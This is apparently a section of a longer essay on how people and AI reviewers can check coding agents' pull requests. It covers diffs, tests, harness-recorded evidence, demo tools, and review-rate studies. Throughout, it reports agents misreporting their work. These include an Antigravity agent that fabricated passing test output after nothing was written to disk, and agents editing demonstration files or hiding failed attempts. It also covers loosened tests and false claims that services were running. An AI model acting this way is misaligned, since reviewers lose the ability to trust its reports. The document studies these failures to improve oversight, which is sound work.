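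A simple limit on the size of a change is harder to justify. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites older research that links larger changes to more defects and longer reviews. The paper examines 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developer, but 61% of the edits that the fix didn't strictly need were to tests and 13% were to documentation. A limit on total lines would therefore discourage agents from writing tests, so a separate limit on program code makes more sense.

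Goel and colleagues reverted one block of each patch at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this standard, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. A stricter check that also compared behaviour reversed the order, so the comparison with developers is uncertain. Reviewers can't safely skim the agents' unneeded blocks, because 89% of them changed what the program did.

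Agents trim their own diffs poorly. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every change and drop the rest, the models removed only about a third of the unneeded code, and a third of what they removed was needed. Asking agents to tidy up can also make a pull request worse. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three Claude models had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an outside program checked the code first and reported nothing to fix, the models left the code alone every time. The test was small, but it suggests giving an agent a specific fault to repair instead of asking for general improvement.

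Edits to existing tests should be listed separately, above new tests and apart from the program code. In the refund example, the heading "1 existing test changed" would lead the reviewer to the loosened line. Agents don't seem unusually prone to altering old tests. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests within 391 Java projects, and those with agent involvement were less likely to modify or delete tests than human ones of the same size. When they did modify tests, they were more likely to add checks. Even if loosened tests are rare, they are serious enough to show separately because loosening a test removes evidence the reviewer would otherwise rely on.

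Software can also restore the old test files and run them against the new code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, removed agents' test changes this way to measure how much the new tests contributed. In the refund example, the old test would fail because the result is $40 instead of the expected $80. A failure doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, because a new policy can make an old test obsolete. In that case, the description should explain the policy.

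New tests also need scrutiny. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that always approves. A test with too many mocks can end up checking little except the mocks. But the tests that agents add are often useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in patched code, the agents' tests caught 68%, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

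Changes to files outside the request should be flagged. In 2018, for example, someone added a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) to event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, and that dependency contained a hidden program for stealing Bitcoin keys. According to *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying message described a routine update, and the theft went unnoticed for months.

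Forbidding changes to files outside the request would be a mistake, because a fix often requires more changes than the person expected. In Goel and colleagues' data, 2,607 of the agents' code blocks lay outside every function that the original developer had changed, and about 38% of those blocks were still needed to pass the tests. Requests rarely list the files to be changed, so the harness could require the agent to list them before it starts, then flag any later additions with a reason for each.

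### Checking the description automatically

Ordinary software can prevent some mismatches by filling in the factual part of the description, such as "3 files changed, 1 existing test edited, no tests added". The agent then writes only what software can't derive from the diff, mainly the reason for the change. If the agent falsely claims to have added a test, the claim will contradict the generated line above it.

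For the rest, a language model can compare the text with the diff. Zhang and colleagues tested six open models on this, using short messages that accompany single commits. They had another model falsify thousands of accurate messages, for instance by inventing an extra change or leaving out a real one. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the six when they used a plain prompt:

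| Falsified part of the message | Share caught |
|---|---|
| An extra change that never happened | 96% |
| A significant change left out | 81% |
| The purpose of the change | 52% |

Invented changes are the easiest mismatch for a model to catch because it can check whether the diff contains them. Catching an omission requires judging which changes were important enough to mention. The diff often doesn't show why a change was made. One falsified message claimed that a debugging line was removed to improve monitoring. gpt-oss-20b accepted this explanation under every prompt, but the line was actually removed because it could cause a bug.

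False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a check on every pull request. Kimi K2, prompted to reason step by step, was among the most cautious models, catching 78% of false messages and wrongly flagging about 7.5% of accurate ones. If 20 of 1,000 pull requests had mismatched descriptions, it would catch about 16 and raise about 74 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct. This estimate assumes that results for short, artificially altered messages carry over to real descriptions. Newer models may well do better.

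Checking one claim at a time gives the reviewer something more specific to confirm. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged an agent's promise of a list with "infinite scroll" because the page had a "Load more" button instead. The detector can also be too literal. When an agent reported that installing a package had created a certain file, the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though installation normally creates it.

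### What a diff leaves out

A pull request can be bad even if its description matches the diff, because the diff shows only what the agent changed, not the work it left out. Among 4,387 agent pull requests in Java and Python that changed program code, Dipongkor and colleagues found that 50.4% changed no tests. People also leave tests out. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, about 60% of pull requests changed test code, whether or not an agent was involved.

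A missing test matters less if older tests already run the new code. However, existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the merged Python pull requests. Of the Python pull requests that changed tests, only 22.5% increased the share of changed lines that the tests ran. A coverage report, which marks the lines that some test has run, would show this gap beside the diff. But it wouldn't expose the refund bug, because the loosened test runs every line of `refund_total` and accepts the wrong answer.

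Documentation can be missing in the same way. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) looks for pull requests that change code without touching any documentation. This measure is easy to compute but crude, because many code changes don't require documentation changes. For features, a reviewer can list each part of the request next to the files that implement it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a developer wanted a text box replaced by a drop-down list. The agent changed one form, the software built successfully, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes. Listing every control next to the files that implemented its change would have shown that these two had been missed.

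Behaviour can also depend on code that the agent didn't change. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection had to make sure that database tables had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) however they were created. Two tests passed, but existing lines in the function made it exit early for tables that already had a certain kind of key, so the step that should have restored their indexes never ran. A reviewer reading the diff would see correct new code and might not see the old lines that caused the problem.

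Reviewers who know a project make up for some of this. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change. The real share is probably higher, because the method misses references that don't use an exact name. Such comments were more common in larger projects, at least up to a medium size, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern. A harness could provide some of the same context by listing the unchanged code that calls each altered function.

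Generated files cause the opposite problem: their diffs show too much. Adding one dependency can rewrite thousands of lines in a lock file, which records the exact version of every outside package. Review sites often collapse such files, and few people would read them in full view. It is safer to regenerate the file from its source and compare the result with the agent's copy. For a lock file, the reviewer also needs a short list of new packages, since one of them could carry malicious code, as in the event-stream attack.

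A misunderstood request is the hardest problem to see, because the code, tests and description can all agree. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) points out that a final diff preserves one outcome of a long exchange. It usually leaves out failed alternatives and assumptions that remained uncertain. The description can restore some of this if it quotes the original request and states how the agent interpreted it. For the refund fix, "Two coats at $40 should bring a refund of $80" would give the reviewer a specific result to check.

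An agent can edit the wrong part of a program even when it has a clear interpretation of the request. One user asked for an error message to appear on a card for choosing an AI model, instead of only when the mouse hovered over the card. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the message would now show on the card. The diff looked sensible and used plausible names, so to spot the mistake there, a reviewer would have needed to know which file draws which part of the screen. Anyone who opened the card would have seen that it hadn't changed.

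## Screenshots, logs and recordings as evidence of an agent's work

To see whether a change works, a reviewer normally has to download the agent's branch and run the software, which can take longer than reading the diff. Several coding agents now test their own changes and attach evidence, such as a screenshot, a screen recording or test output. The value of this evidence depends largely on whether the agent wrote it or ordinary software recorded it.

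Suppose an agent's report contains the line "48 passed". If the agent typed that line, it can be wrong in the same way as the rest of the report, because a model that has just written "the feature is finished" can easily write matching test output. If the harness copied the line from the test command's output, the agent could fake it only by doing something the log would show, such as running a command that just prints "48 passed". This works only if the harness keeps the log where the agent can't edit it.

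Software captures screenshots and recordings, but the agent decides what to click and when to start recording. A recording is therefore good evidence that something appeared on screen, but the agent may have left out the case that fails.

### What current products show

These are the designs of four coding products, dated because such products change every few months.

| Product | What the user sees | When | What produced it | Can the user trace a claim? |
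|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity (2026) | Plan and task list | Before and during coding | The agent | No, they describe intentions |
| | Walkthrough, sometimes with a screenshot or recording | After coding | The agent's text, with images from the browser | Only claims that the images cover |
| | List of browser actions | During the run | The harness | Yes, each click has a screenshot |
| OpenAI Codex (2025) | Report that cites logs and test output | At the end | The agent's text, with links to recorded output | Yes, where the agent gives a citation |
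| Cursor cloud agents (2026) | Screenshots, videos and log references | With the pull request | Software records what the agent chooses to do | Partly |
| GitHub Copilot (2026) | Log of commands and the agent's comments | Step by step | The harness and the agent | Yes, by reading the run |

Google (2025) promoted Antigravity at launch with the phrase "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", arguing that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Its documentation defines an Artifact as anything the agent creates to do its work or communicate it. This includes both browser recordings and the agent's own prose, although a recording is much stronger evidence.

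According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent finishes by writing a walkthrough that summarises how it verified the app. The walkthrough can include a screenshot or a recording, but without one it is just a longer completion report. The side panel in Google's *Browser Subagent View* is a more reliable record. It lists every click, scroll and page visit, and a red dot on a screenshot marks where each click landed. A user who doubts that the agent pressed "Save" can check the panel, but has to expand it first because the normal view hides it.

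Programmers can also call Google's agent from their own software. The Python sample in Google's *Antigravity agent*, which covers the September 2026 version, asks the agent to save a summary of news stories as a PDF, then prints the agent's closing text without checking that the PDF exists. A company that copied the sample unchanged would see only the agent's report that it had finished.

Codex links claims to their sources most directly. According to OpenAI's launch post, it cites terminal logs and test outputs so that users can trace its steps. If Codex reports that all 48 tests passed, the user can open the cited output and might find "45 passed, 3 skipped". However, according to OpenAI's system card, the model was "trained to" provide this evidence, so the citations depend on the model's behaviour and it could leave one out. It also chooses which output to cite. The agent from an earlier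 section that kept only the lines containing "Checked" could have cited its filtered output accurately and still missed the error.

A company can keep a fuller record with the command-line version of Codex, which can export an event for every tool call showing the arguments, the output and whether the call succeeded. Storing these events on another machine would put them out of the agent's reach.

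Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, gives each cloud agent a virtual machine with its own desktop and browser. Cursor's *Capabilities* explains that the agent attaches screenshots, videos and log references to its pull request. The agent tests the change and records a video once the feature seems to work. If the demonstration fails, it discards the video, tries to fix the problem and records again. The final video therefore shows that the feature worked at least once, but not how many attempts failed before it.

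A video of an agent's work can leave out some of what the agent tested. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that had to replace a fixed label with one that showed "No linter errors" for clean files and "Found N errors" for others. The agent tested both cases, but their description of the video mentions only the clean file. A viewer who saw only that case would have to trust the agent about the other.

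In another example, a switch kept the new feature hidden. The agent bypassed the switch to record its demonstration, then restored it before submitting the code. It also merged in other people's recent changes and resolved the conflicts. These steps were reasonable, but the code in the video may have differed from the code in the pull request. Cursor also lets the user take over the agent's desktop and try the software, which is a good way to check a case the video missed.

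An agent's screenshots and recordings sometimes don't reach the pull request. In *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reported pull requests with no images or videos, and the reply called this a known issue with a newly launched feature. The pull request should state that a recording is missing, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the upload failed or the agent never tested the change. Screenshots may also expose private data. If a team turns on the setting that embeds Cursor's artefacts in GitHub descriptions, anyone with the long web address can open them without logging in. A team that tests with real customer records should leave that setting off.

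Logs can reveal problems with an agent's method that the finished diff may hide. The blogger davep (2026) read through a Copilot run on GitHub and saw that the agent had recognised the best way to update a lock file, which was to have the packaging tool uv rebuild it. The agent then looked up the package's download addresses and fingerprints and decided to edit the file by hand instead. The two methods could produce similar diffs, but a reviewer who knows the agent edited the file by hand has a reason to regenerate it and compare.

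Users also can't check evidence that the app doesn't display. In February 2026, Willison (2026) asked Claude to test some new web pages and judge from screenshots whether they looked right. The Claude iPhone app didn't yet display images that the agent had opened, so a user of the app could read the agent's opinion of the screenshots but not see the screenshots themselves.

### Showboat

Willison explains in *Agentic manual testing* that he likes to see a feature working before he releases it, even if its tests pass. He built a small tool, Showboat, that an agent uses to build a demonstration document from commands and their output. He designed it to give agents fewer chances to misreport their work.

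The refund bug from the previous section shows how it works. An agent that claims to have fixed refunds for multiple items could run these commands:

```bash
showboat init demo.md 'Refund for two coats'
showboat note demo.md 'Two coats at $40 should bring a refund of $80.'
showboat exec demo.md bash 'python refund.py --price 40 --quantity 2'
```

The first command creates the document and the second adds a sentence written by the agent. The third runs the refund program and saves both the command and whatever it prints. If the bug is still there, the document will look roughly like this:

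```text
Two coats at $40 should bring a refund of $80.

Command:  python refund.py --price 40 --quantity 2
Output:   40
```

A reader can see the contradiction without knowing any Python. The agent wrote the expected result, but it didn't write the 40.

The agent could still change the 40 afterwards, because the document is an ordinary text file. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, Willison (2026) reports seeing agents edit the file directly instead of using the tool. He warns that the output in it may not reflect what happened, but doesn't say how often agents make such edits.

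*Showboat* (2026), the tool's documentation, describes a `verify` command that reruns every code block and lists any output that has changed. If an agent had replaced the 40 with 80, `verify` would reveal the edit as long as the refund program still printed 40. But a command that prints the time will cause a false alarm because its output changes on every run. Rerunning a command that issues a refund could pay the customer twice, so `verify` should run on a test copy. `verify` also skips images, and Willison himself is "not entirely convinced" by its design.

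Some misleading documents would pass `verify`. The command `echo 80` prints 80 every time without testing anything, so the reader still has to look at the command. Showboat also provides `pop`, which removes the latest entry and is meant for clearing up failed commands. An agent can use it to make a demonstration that worked on the fourth attempt look like one that worked immediately. If the harness kept a separate copy of every command and its output, that copy could reveal both removed attempts and edited results.

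In the 14 February 2026 version of Showboat, the `image` command copies an existing picture into the document. It doesn't record when or how the agent made the picture, so an agent could attach a screenshot taken before its latest change.

*Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* describes a tool Willison released in June that records videos from a script. The agent writes a list of steps, such as clicking a button or filling in a box, and browser software carries them out while recording the screen. A reviewer can read the steps and run them again, which is much harder with an improvised recording.

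Willison's own example also shows why the script behind a video is worth reading. The video demonstrates a button that copies a template to the clipboard, and the page then displays "Copied". A few lines near the top of the script replace the browser's clipboard with a stand-in that always accepts the text. This is a common testing technique, but it means the video can't show whether copying works with a real clipboard, and someone who watched only the video wouldn't know about the replacement.

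### The "Accept all" report

A user of Antigravity describes a more serious case in *Antigravity bug* (2026), posted on Google's developer forum on 15 May. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, was working on software that decides which traffic may go to the cloud. After more than three hours, Antigravity's diff viewer showed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and its walkthrough included test output that listed three named tests as passed.

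The user could not find either of the two new files. One of the supposedly edited files had last changed about two weeks earlier, and the project's history contained no matching commits. The user concluded that "Accept all" had written nothing to disk and that the agent had made up the test results.

This is one user's account, and some parts are less certain than others. The user reports that none of the seven changes existed, but the report also includes a statement by the agent that the user had found one of them on disk, uncommitted. The Git output in the report lists modified and new content in the part of the project where five of the seven files belonged, but doesn't identify it. The user's search of the whole disk hid error messages, so it would have silently skipped any folders it had no permission to read. The direct checks for the two new files are stronger evidence because they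 covered the exact locations where the agent claimed to have put them.

When the user presented these findings, the agent wrote that it had entered a "simulated success loop". It said its edits stayed in a staging area until the user accepted them, although its file tools had already returned messages such as "Created file". It also said it had made up the test output. This explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's story about panicking, because a model wrote it in response to an accusation.

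The harness's record of the test command would be better evidence. There are three main possibilities:

| Record of the test command | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No such command | The agent never ran the tests |
| An error about missing files | The agent ran them and misreported the result |
| Three passed tests | The files existed somewhere when the tests ran, or the tool returned a false result |

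The user's post includes debugging information from an earlier turn that crashed, but not the record of this command. The user offered Google more logs. Google had not replied in the thread one day after the post.

The "Created file" messages are a problem even if the agent invented everything else. If its explanation is right, ordinary software reported a file as created when it had only prepared a proposal. Harness-recorded evidence can therefore mislead too, if the software records a request before the change takes effect. The user asks Google to make "Accept all" return a list of the changes that succeeded and failed, and to make the agent consult it before reporting. The software could show the same information to the user:

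```text
Accept all: 0 of 7 files written
Tests run since then: none
```

The user describes two other false reports from the same five days. In one, the agent reported that a service was active, but the user checked the service directly and found it restarting over and over. In the other, the agent reported writing six items, but the user opened them and found that three were empty outlines.

### Evidence for a repaired web form

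Suppose customers complain that a shop's address form loses their flat numbers. The agent finds that the page empties the flat-number box after each save, removes the line that empties it and reports, "Flat numbers now save correctly." The remaining code, slightly simplified, is:

```javascript
saveButton.onclick = () => {
  send("/address", { street: street.value, city: city.value });
  showMessage("Address saved");
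};
```

The second line sends the street and the city to the shop's server but leaves out the flat number. The third displays "Address saved" without waiting for the server to answer. If the agent types "Flat 3", clicks the button and takes a screenshot, the picture will show "Flat 3" in the box and the message beside it. This doesn't prove that the shop saved the flat number, because the box only contains what the agent just typed.

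A recording of the same steps would be just as misleading. The agent's test might also pass if it uses a fake server that accepts any address. When someone reloads the page, though, the browser requests the stored address from the real server, and the box is empty.

| Claim | Screenshot after saving | Recording of typing and saving | Test log | Reload of the saved address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form has a box for the flat number | Yes | Yes | If a test checks the page | Yes |
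| Clicking "Save" displays the message | No, it doesn't show the click | Yes | If a test clicks the button | No |
| The server stores the flat number | No | No | If a test reads it back from a real database | Yes, for this address |
| The form rejects an address without a street | No | If the agent tries one | If a test tries one | No |
| Other customers' addresses are unchanged | No | No | No | No |

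The last claim needs a state diff of the address records. The third is the one customers care about, and the agent can easily record evidence for it by continuing the video for a few more seconds. In the format of Willison's video tool, the script could be:

```yaml
scenes:
  - name: Save a flat number
    open: http://localhost:8000/address
    do:
      - fill:
          into: "#flat"
          text: "Flat 3"
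      - click: "#save"
      - wait_for: "text=Address saved"
  - name: Open the saved address
    open: http://localhost:8000/account
    do:
      - wait_for: "text=Flat 3"
```

The second scene opens the customer's account page, which displays the stored address. With the faulty code, "Flat 3" never appears there. The test customer must not already have that flat number on file, or the old value could make the repair look successful. Some pages also keep a copy of unfinished forms in the browser, so the second scene is safer in a new browser session.

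Even a good recording shows only the version of the code that the agent recorded. The harness can label the recording with the commit hash and compare it with the latest commit in the pull request. If the agent has changed the code since, as Cursor's agent did with the hidden feature, the harness can rerun the script on the final version.

### More to read

More evidence gives the reviewer more to look at, and Google's point about logs is reasonable. *Autonomous coding agents* reproduces the log of a Codex run meant to improve the labels in a user interface. The first 17 entries are about reading two files of instructions and background, which took so long partly because the developer had named a file `AGENT.md` and Codex was looking for `AGENTS.md`. These entries are of little use to someone who only wants to know whether the labels are right.

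Videos can take even longer, because people can't skim them as easily as text. A reviewer with 20 pull requests a day and a three-minute video for each would need an hour just to watch them. Replacing the evidence with the agent's summary would save time, but the reviewer would then be back to relying on the completion report. It is better for the harness to keep everything and show a short index, with failures first. For the address form, it might look like this:

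```text
FAILED   Flat number missing after reload    video at 0:41
PASSED   12 of 12 tests, 1 with fake server  log line 208
PASSED   Recorded version = pull request     commit a41f9c
```

Most reviewers could send the work back after reading the first line. The other lines show them where to look if they disagree. The harness should fill in the results, and the agent can help choose what to test.

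Another risk is that people will watch the video instead of reading the diff. Cursor's announcement, *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, says the artefacts let developers validate the work "before diving into the diff", which is sensible if they still read the diff afterwards. In the refund example from the previous section, the agent also lowered the minimum order for free shipping, and a video about refunds would not have shown that.

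Google says in its launch post that Artifacts help users review an agent's work and build trust, while Nelle and Robbins say that Cursor's artifacts let users validate the work quickly. Neither source reports a test of whether users catch more errors with this evidence. If a polished video increases trust, people could even approve more faulty work. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty runs, some with recordings and some without, and count the errors they miss and the sound work they reject.

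## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

People can find an error in a diff or a recording only if they examine it, and agents can produce changes faster than people can examine them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this problem at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

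The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, it then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 (a factor of 1.5) while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (a factor of 1.1), the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. Developers chose when to start, so part of the gain could have another cause.

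The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased the number by a factor of 1.46.

The company's total pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

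| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the extra review work was approving pull requests without comment, which the median reviewer did roughly twice as often as before. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

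### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The share of pull requests that projects merged barely changed, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. But people can revert a mistake only after they notice it, so silent errors could increase for months without affecting the revert rate. For example, if an agent's change makes a shop refund one coat when a customer returned two, the change can stay in place until a customer complains.

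Developers can also fix a mistake with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. However, they had no data on which files each fix touched.

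Rapid growth in the number of changes also makes the revert rate look better. If 2 in 100 changes are faulty, people take three months to notice, and the number of changes doubles in the meantime, the company will record 2 reverts among 200 changes and report a rate of 1%. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and say they can't rule out harm to quality.

An invented example shows how far errors could rise. Suppose 6% of changes are silently wrong. At first there are 100 changes, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. Later there are 200, and the hurried reviewers catch 50%:

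100 × 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8 errors left

200 × 0.06 × 0.50 = 6 errors left

Doubling the output alone would have left 3.6 errors, and less careful review accounts for the other 2.4. To keep the number of remaining errors at 1.8, reviewers would have to catch 85% of the wrong changes with half as much time per change. The problem would be hard to see in the revert rate. If people notice and revert one in six of the remaining errors during the period, these reverts would rise from 0.3% of changes to 0.5%.

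### What people miss in experiments

The 70% and 50% figures are assumptions, but a few experiments have measured how well people detect errors in agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

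In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could intervene as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. That happened to six participants, and only three noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket, when it had added only two.

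The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants saw a question and the agent's answer, then judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary of the run | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

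Participants did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, and several said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. For the aquarium question, "open the price page, find the prices, calculate the saving" is a sensible plan even if one of the prices is a guess. But each summary came with its own three questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

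The third study corrected for this by rotating the questions between two displays. One was Magentic-UI's ordinary list of steps, and the other added the checklist, with each item linked to its evidence. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary list and 77% with the checklist. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary list.

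Participants who found an error did so faster with the checklist, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the checklist also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Ticks based on checks by ordinary software might have helped more, but the study didn't test them.

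The 54% detection rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday review. Participants knew that judging the answer was their whole task, and many used the browser to redo the agent's work. But they had about five minutes for each question, and some might have spent longer on something important.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work on Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misread it. In the refund example, running the existing tests would be a generic check, while returning two coats would expose the bug.

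This suggests that a failing test helps a reviewer more than a tidier account of the run does. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they didn't look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Such a user will examine a change only if a check fails.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may have a more modest effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages, although their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many each person found, so the study can't show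 whether the extra time helped. Fourteen participants used the prompt displayed with the label to judge or understand the code, which is a reason to include the original prompt in a pull request.

### Errors people expect to miss

Unlike experiments, reports from everyday use leave out the errors that nobody noticed. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started by searching 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for complaints, which they sorted into 23 types of failure. These include reporting actions the agent never took, exceeding the scope of the task and getting around a security control.

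In a later survey of 73 experienced users, only 36 gave a specific example of a failure when first asked for one, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. When participants then read short scenarios, each type was recognised from experience by at least one of them. A company that only asks its staff what has gone wrong with their agents will therefore get an incomplete list.

Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the types they considered more serious as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). These ratings measure opinions about written scenarios, not how often people detect the failures. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice, which may partly be because someone who never noticed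 a failure wouldn't know they had experienced it.

Permission prompts don't guarantee attention either. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they approved commands without examining them. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

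A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose they approve 95 of 100 prompts, and five of the 100 ask them to approve harmful actions. The five prompts they refused could be the harmful ones, in which case they blocked all the harm, or five harmless ones, in which case every harmful action went ahead. The approval rate is 95% either way, so a company needs to know how often people refuse the prompts they should refuse.

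### How well AI reviewers do

At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the target. Public projects rely on it too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. Its counts imply that only 12,975 had any recorded review, and that people took part in 5,350 of those, about 16% of the total. Maintainers may have looked at others without leaving a comment. (The figure of 61.4% in the section on pull requests matches the share with no recorded review of any kind, by people or software.)

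The best evidence on what AI reviewers find comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026). They built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,800 pull requests that had introduced bugs. People had caught some of the bugs during review and others only after the merge. They didn't tell the AI reviewer that there was a bug, and they counted a success if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

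Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in public projects. It found 79.6% of those that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered afterwards. The 64.2% is impressive because those bugs had reached the main version despite whatever review the project did at the time. Progress has been fast, since Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% overall five months earlier.

Results were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The AI reviewers also did worse on larger pull requests, and some trusted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. The benchmark includes only bugs that people eventually noticed, so it can't measure how well AI reviewers find errors that everyone has missed.

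False alarms are harder to measure, because a comment can be correct without concerning the known bug. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws, and on versions with the flaws fixed. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74%. Neither flagged a fixed version for the old flaw, but both reported almost as many findings on the fixed versions as on the flawed ones. Claude Opus 5.5's average fell by only 13%. Some of the remaining findings might be real problems, but a developer can't tell whether a change is safe from the number of findings.

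If an agent acts on unnecessary review comments, it makes further changes to the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Haiku and Sonnet received GitHub Copilot's reviews of five pull requests that were already correct, and each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. People are more selective: *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The other AI suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, since developers may ignore good advice more readily from software than from a colleague.

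An AI reviewer's verdict can also contradict its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In some cases, it may have decided that the request didn't require the missing behaviour. A company that shows people only "approved" would hide the defects the model had named.

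### When the author and the reviewer share a mistake

Agents usually check their own work before anyone else sees it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a command line. The agents tried to check almost every solution, but on average the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired about half of those. At those rates, out of 100 wrong solutions, the agents would repair roughly 30, recognise but fail to repair 31, and miss 39.

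A model's review of its own code may fail because nobody asked it the right question. In more than 3,000 trials for Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blogger had five models write code for ten common situations and then review it. The models caught 13% of the faults that would matter in a live system. When the blogger asked a pointed question about each fault, the models caught all of them.

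A model reviewed a piece of code that copied a database table to a file. The code loaded the whole table into memory first, but the review praised it for reading the rows one at a time. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the model calculated that they would need about 500 GB of memory and concluded that the program would crash.

This is one blogger's result, and a pointed question reveals much of the answer. A fair test would also ask the same questions about correct code, because a model that always reported a problem would score 100% too. Still, many such questions, like "What happens if two copies of this run at once?", apply to almost any program. A company can write them down once and ask the model the same questions about every change.

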